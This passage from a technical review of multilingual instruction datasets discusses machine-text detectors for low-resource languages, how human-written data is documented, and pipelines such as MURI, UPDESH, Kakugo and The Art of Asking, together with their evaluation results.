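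The choice of detector is critical for smaller languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. One public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of these passages as machine-generated. When Ozaman adjusted the thresholds of five such detectors to allow about 1% false alarms, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine-generated text.

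Training detectors on Kazakh text helped, but it also biased them against short texts. One detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written, and 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words, partly because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones. A developer who deleted every flagged record would lose many short human texts and make the baseline less like ordinary writing. Ozaman's improved detector flagged only 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85.2% of text from the models whose output it was trained on, but only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. These figures may be slightly optimistic, since Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing test results.

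In *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a detector for Urdu reached 91% accuracy on a balanced set of human and generated texts. In practice, the generated share may be much smaller. If 50 of 1,000 records were generated and the detector was 91% accurate on each kind of text, it would flag about 46 of the generated records and 86 of the 950 human ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Translating the text into English first does not solve the problem, because *CEAID* (2025) cites a test in which machine-translated human writing was wrongly flagged more often than human writing originally in English.

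Most researchers rely on weaker signs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model use, usually from the style or unusually fast work, and only five had used an automatic detector. Speed is a doubtful clue. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model users took longer than other participants (a median of about 10 minutes versus 6), though the difference was not statistically significant.

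### Invented prompts or logged requests?

Even prompts that people certainly wrote may differ from what users ask. Databricks employees wrote Dolly's requests to fit eight categories, and Aya volunteers were encouraged to write about their culture, literature and history. In both projects, the person who wrote a request usually wrote its answer too, and so had little reason to ask something they couldn't answer. Logged requests, such as those in WildChat, come from people who wanted a reply.

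Direct measurements of the difference are hard to find, so the table below is based instead on how people produce each kind of prompt.

| Question about a model | Better source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it refuse ordinary requests? | Logged | The mix of requests reflects real use of the site |
| Does it cope with vague or misspelled requests? | Logged | Annotators tend to write complete, tidy prompts |
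| Does it know a local form of poetry? | Invented | Writers can cover subjects that few users ask about |
| How does it respond to rare, dangerous requests? | Invented | Writers can produce enough examples to measure |
| Do its answers resemble a person's? | Invented, with answers | Chatbot logs contain only models' replies |

Logs represent only a particular site's users, such as the students on compar:IA. Logged text also isn't guaranteed to be human-written, because a user may paste in text that a model wrote or translated.

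Logs can also show how much real people differ from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) pairs English WildChat conversations about coding and writing in which different users had similar goals. The difference between two real users is a baseline for judging how much a simulated user differs from a real one. A developer could compare invented and logged prompts in the same way.

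### What must the documentation record?

A dataset-wide label such as "human-written" hides most of these problems. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) calls its own distinction between synthetic and other data "an imperfect one", because a dataset like Dolly may start as human writing and then be machine-translated. A human-written baseline therefore needs information about how each record was produced.

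| Item | What to record | What it allows a developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | An anonymous identifier, first language and dialect | Count the writers and adjust the margin of error |
| Tools | Rules on models, translators and websites; any help used | Separate unaided writing from assisted writing |
| Date | When the person wrote the text | Judge which tools were available |
| Source language | The original language and any translation system | Exclude or separately test translated text |
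| Edits | The text before and after, and who or what changed it | Tell a new answer from a lightly corrected one |

Databricks states in Dolly's documentation that it told the employees who wrote the data not to use generative AI, and that they could consult Wikipedia for some categories but no other website. Willison (2023) reported Dolly's release in April 2023 and put the number of employees at 5,000. ChatGPT was already available by then, so the claim that humans wrote the data depends on the employees having followed the rule.

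Using only text from before ChatGPT would rule out ChatGPT's output but not machine translation. When Ozaman checked a random sample of 52 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, five read like machine translations and only 33 were free of defects. People's own writing may also be changing. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people increasingly use words typical of language models, so a baseline written in 2026 may differ from one written in 2021 even if nobody used a model.

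The Aya project shows why records of edits are useful. Its organisers kept original pairs separate from edited ones, so they could draw the human-written test prompts only from the originals and leave out corrected machine translations.

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend recording which tool a worker used, what kind of help it gave and how much the worker relied on it. They also advise researchers to publish their rules for excluding suspicious responses and to compare results with and without those responses. Six of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use kept such responses in their data without treating them differently, so anyone who reused that data would have no way to find them.

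## Can better pipelines do without human writers?

If human-written sets are small, uneven and sometimes partly written by chatbots, developers may do better to improve their pipelines than to recruit more writers. Most languages will never have a large human-written set anyway. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that put more than 2,400 languages, with 1.2 billion speakers, in the group with the least data. Models now write fluently in many languages, and a careful pipeline can beat crude translation, as EuroAlpaca's repair of broken tasks showed.

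*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its pipeline takes only the name of a language as input. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then generates topics and situations, writes requests and answers about them, and translates some English instruction data. The team trained a student model with about 3 billion parameters on this data, and repeated the process for 54 languages for less than $50 each. In 44 of them, the student scored higher on every available test than it had before this training. Native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba also mostly preferred the student's answers. These speakers belonged to the research team but didn't know which model had written which answer.

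Three other methods are meant to fix particular faults of translated and model-generated data. One keeps human-written answers, one has the model work from local source text, and one rewrites translated requests.

### Reverse instructions

*MURI* (Köksal, Thaler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the answer and works back to the request. For example, the answer might be an Arabic article about the history of the Al-Azhar Mosque in Cairo.

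1. A program picks the article from Wikipedia or from CulturaX, a large collection of web pages.
2. MADLAD-400, an open translation system, translates it into English.
3. Mixtral 8x7B, a mainly English model, reads four examples and writes a request that the article would answer: "Describe the history of the Al-Azhar Mosque."
4. MADLAD-400 translates the request into Arabic, and the program pairs it with the original Arabic article.

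The English version of the article is only an intermediate step. The student model is given the translated request but trained to produce the human-written article, so training does little to make it imitate the translator's wording. The method also does most of its translation into English, the direction that works better. For the languages with the least data, MADLAD-400 averaged 45.5 into English and 28.8 out of it on chrF, a simpler version of chrF++. Only the short request has to be translated out of English. *LuxInstruct* (2025) avoids even that by pairing human-written Luxembourgish answers with requests in other languages.

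The resulting dataset has 2,228,499 pairs in 200 languages. Reverse instructions produced 1,718,449 of them, and the rest come from WikiHow guides and existing task collections. Native speakers of 13 languages each rated 100 random pairs made this way by reverse instructions. The table converts their five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.75 means 4 out of 5.

| Language | Request fits answer | Correct language in request | Correct language in answer | Not phrased as a request |
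|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Korean | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Bavarian | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 9% |

On average, the human-written answers scored lower for correctness than the machine-translated requests. The filters left in many of the web pages' menus, advertisements and repeated headings. Some pages may not be human-written at all. *The Art of Asking* cites a 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues, *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated*.

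The Bavarian requests were rated worst. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and MADLAD-400 mixed it with Standard German. The other 12 rated languages are all national languages with plenty of text online, so the ratings are weak evidence about most of the 200 languages.

Köksal and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on the data for the 101 languages it supports. On a translated version of the MMLU exams, the model scored 36.0%, compared with 31.5% for mT0, an older model built on mT5, and 37.3% for the Aya model, which was trained on far more data. Command R+ rated the new model's answers better than mT0's in 59% of comparisons and worse in 28%. But mT0 was trained on standard language-processing tasks such as classification, so it is a weak baseline for open-ended writing. The team didn't run this comparison against Aya.

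A smaller experiment did compare the two datasets in ten languages, including Lao, Welsh and Kazakh, for which Aya has only translated data. The team trained a separate model for each language on up to 15,000 examples from each source.

| Training data | Classifying Bible verses | Wins against human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aya, translated | 35.1% | 3.4% |
| MURI | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| Both | 37.2% | 3.8% |

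MURI's answers helped slightly with classification but did worse than translated data in open-ended writing. The writing test put MURI at a disadvantage because the test questions came from Dolly, which Aya's translated data includes. The team also translated the models' answers into English before another model judged them, which would hide any gain in natural wording. The content of the data probably matters too, since an encyclopedia article is good prose but rarely what someone wants in reply to a question. All the win rates are so low that none of these models would be much use as a chatbot.

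### Generating from local source text

Chitale and colleagues use human-written text as a source of facts and have a model write both the request and the answer. Their dataset has about 9.5 million records in 13 Indian languages and English. They argue that arithmetic and logic depend little on culture, so they had Llama 3.1 405B translate existing English exercises in these subjects. The translations make up about three-quarters of the dataset.

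For the rest, Qwen3 235B worked from Wikipedia pages in each language. For question answering, it wrote a question that required facts from different parts of a page, then answered it. For creative writing, it turned the page into a story, then wrote a request that the story would satisfy. The team also followed Wikipedia's categories on Indian culture to collect 26,800 items about festivals, food, crafts and religious practices.

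Native speakers checked 2,000 of the generated records in five languages. On a scale from 0 to 2, only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were 0. Serious faults therefore seem rare, but most ratings were 2, so the scale couldn't distinguish acceptable from excellent writing. For the translated part, the team relied on round-trip translation instead of such ratings.

They then fine-tuned Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on this dataset and on three others. IndicAlign is an earlier collection for Indian languages that combines translated, generated and crowdsourced data. The first three rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the others show chrF scores.

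| Test | Before tuning | Bactrian-X | IndicAlign | Aya Collection | UPDESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 54.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 74.4 |
| Local exams (INCLUDE) | 45.5 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Trivia | 68.3 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 71.8 | 60.1 |
| Translating sentences from English | 30.2 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 45.8 |
| Translating conversations from English | 33.3 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 27.8 |
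| Summaries | 17.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 21.7 |

UPDESH helped most with reading comprehension, sentence translation and summarization, which all closely resemble tasks in the dataset. It did not help with trivia, where it made Phi-4 worse, and it made little difference on INCLUDE. With Llama 3.1 8B, UPDESH gave the lowest INCLUDE score of the four datasets, 30.6 against 39.1 for Bactrian-X. Training on hundreds of thousands of questions about Indian culture thus did not reliably improve results on local exams. This fits the earlier evidence that instruction data changes the way a model answers more than its factual knowledge.

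Chitale and colleagues also trained Phi-4 on each part of the dataset alone. With only the translated part, its average on the writing tests fell from 28.6 to 1.8. With only the generated part, it rose to 32.0, nearly the same as with both. The team concludes that generating from local text is better than translating, but the two parts also contain different tasks. The translated part consists of puzzles, mathematics, classification and similar exercises, while the generated part includes translation and summaries, which the writing tests measure. A fairer test would use the same tasks in both parts.

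A further comparison used 4,399 questions about health, education, money and law that people had asked in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A version of UPDESH with shorter training texts came first with 1,696, followed by IndicAlign with 1,659 and the ordinary version of UPDESH with 1,607. A 37-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of the time, so the best version was only slightly ahead of IndicAlign, the older collection.

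### Rewriting the request

*The Art of Asking* changes translated requests before a model answers them. The team translated up to 10,000 English requests from real users into each of 12 European languages. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote them in three ways, making the wording more natural, replacing foreign references with local ones, or making the task harder. In one example, a German request about Thanksgiving first gets the German word for a harvest festival and then becomes a request about Christmas in Germany. The same Gemma model wrote all the answers.

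The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on each version. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained on plain translations.

| Requests | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | Mathematics | Wins, difficult requests | Wins, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| More natural | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7% | 63.8% |
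| More natural and local | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| More natural and harder | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half local, half harder | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7% | 66.9% |

Natural wording alone improved open-ended answers but barely changed the other scores. Local references brought larger gains, which supports the view that foreign content does more harm than stiff phrasing. But they also raised mathematics scores by almost ten points, which local relevance can't easily explain. The rewriting probably made some other useful change that the study doesn't identify. The advantage of the harder requests is simpler to explain, since their answers were more than twice as long and gave the model more text to learn from.

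Rewriting also can't supply questions that English speakers never asked. One original request was about holding two jobs in the United Kingdom. Rewriting made the Spanish version more idiomatic, but it was still about British employment. Gemma's instructions were to keep places that were essential to a question, which is sensible for a single record but means the dataset still covers the subjects English speakers chose.

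### What stays human

None of these pipelines removes people completely. The table shows what they still contribute.

| Method | Source text | Request | Answer | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MURI | Human text in the language | Model, then translated | People | Pairs in 13 of 200 languages |
| UPDESH, generated part | Wikipedia in the language | Model | Model | Pairs in 5 of 13 Indian languages |
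| UPDESH, translated part | Existing English data | Translated | Translated | None; round-trip translation |
| *The Art of Asking* | English users' requests | Translated, then rewritten | Model | Trained model's answers in 2 of 12 languages |
| Kakugo | Web pages, for some records | Model or translated | Model or translated | Trained model's answers in 3 of 54 languages |

Even Kakugo uses human text for some of its requests, which the teacher generates from up to 10,000 web pages in the language. Each request is for a translation of a page, a summary of it or an answer to a question about it. Devine and colleagues compared this source with their others in 14 languages, using the same amount of training text for each single source. The translation column shows chrF++ scores, and the other two show the percentage of correct answers.

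| Training data | Reading comprehension | Topic classification | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 66.5 | 37.6 |
| Requests from invented topics | 39.8 | 65.6 | 29.9 |
| Requests from invented situations | 39.4 | 64.7 | 31.7 |
| Requests about web pages | 43.1 | 67.1 | 36.3 |
| Translated English data | 41.6 | 62.2 | 32.8 |
| All sources, without a size limit | 48.8 | 74.9 | 44.9 |

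The requests about web pages gave the best results of any single source on these three tests, though the sources differed little on two others. Human text may have helped, but so may the tasks, because the tests require reading, classifying and translating passages. The large improvement came only when the team combined all the sources and used several times as much data.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) produced its most robust Basque models using model-generated instructions in Basque and English, but found that ordinary Basque text was essential for the models to learn the language. Good generated instructions can therefore reduce the need for human-written requests and answers, but they don't replace the books, articles and web pages that people wrote for other reasons.

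### When the model barely knows the language

A pipeline that relies on a model's knowledge works worst in the languages where it is most needed. Devine and colleagues say their pipeline would produce nothing useful for Kalamang, a language their teacher model may not know. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for languages with little data, likewise requires a model that can already write acceptable text in the target language.

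Problems also appear in larger languages. When Qwen3 translated English into Assamese for UPDESH, it often wrote Bengali, which uses the same script. In *The Art of Asking*, Gemma made the requests harder and a program then removed text in the wrong language, leaving only 5,287 of roughly 10,000 Basque records, compared with 9,517 for German.

*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) tested ten teacher models in six languages. It combined measures of the generated data with the student models' test results into one score, where zero is average. Every teacher scored above zero in German and Spanish, and nine of the ten scored below zero in Arabic. Teachers tended to do better in languages with more text on the web. Larger teachers were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.14, compared with 0.47 for Gemma 3 4B. With only nine models of known size, the study can't rule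 out a moderate effect of size, but it shows that choosing the largest model is a poor rule.

In a further test on Tagalog, replacing public instruction data with data from GPT-4o mini changed the student model's score by only 0.43 percentage points. Data from a better-suited teacher model improved the score more. For languages with very little data, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining generated data with targeted data collection.

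### Who checks the generator?

A model that confuses two languages when writing may also confuse them when grading. In *The Art of Asking*, Gemma 3 27B rewrote the requests, answered them and scored the quality of both, while its base version measured how natural they were. The team used GPT-4.1 to judge the trained models, but warns that it too may favour translationese. People compared answers to 80 creative-writing prompts and favoured the model trained on rewritten requests. They did so only in German and Spanish, where translation already works well.

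UPDESH compares a model judge directly with people. GPT-4o and native speakers gave the same rating 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45% to 60% of the time on fluency and on whether a character stayed consistent in a conversation. The toxicity figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost none of the text was toxic. People mostly gave top marks for fluency, so when GPT-4o disagreed, it must usually have been stricter. The ratings don't show whether it saw faults that weren't there or the raters were lenient. Either way, a developer who used GPT-4o to filter the data would keep different records than native speakers would.

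Simple programs can catch some errors that a model misses. For example, a language identifier removed the Bengali text from the Assamese data, but it could not have detected a fluent but false description of an Assamese wedding. Checking the description against Wikipedia would not always reveal the error either. Chitale and colleagues expect Wikipedia to cover urban customs better than rural or minority ones.

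Human checks can cost more than generation. Chitale and colleagues paid two dollars per record. At that rate, checking 100 records in each of Kakugo's 54 languages would cost $10,800. The Kakugo team spent at most about a quarter of that on generating the data and training the models. Speakers may also have objections that no quality score would reveal. Devine and colleagues note that some communities don't want their language automated, and advise developers to work with the community where possible.

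Where some human-written data exists, developers must choose whether to train on it or test with it. *BYOL* (2026), a method for adding languages to existing models, trains on native Aya examples when they are available. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* keeps Aya's few thousand Wolof instructions out of training and uses them for evaluation. They would have added little to the much larger translated set, but there are few other public tests of Wolof.
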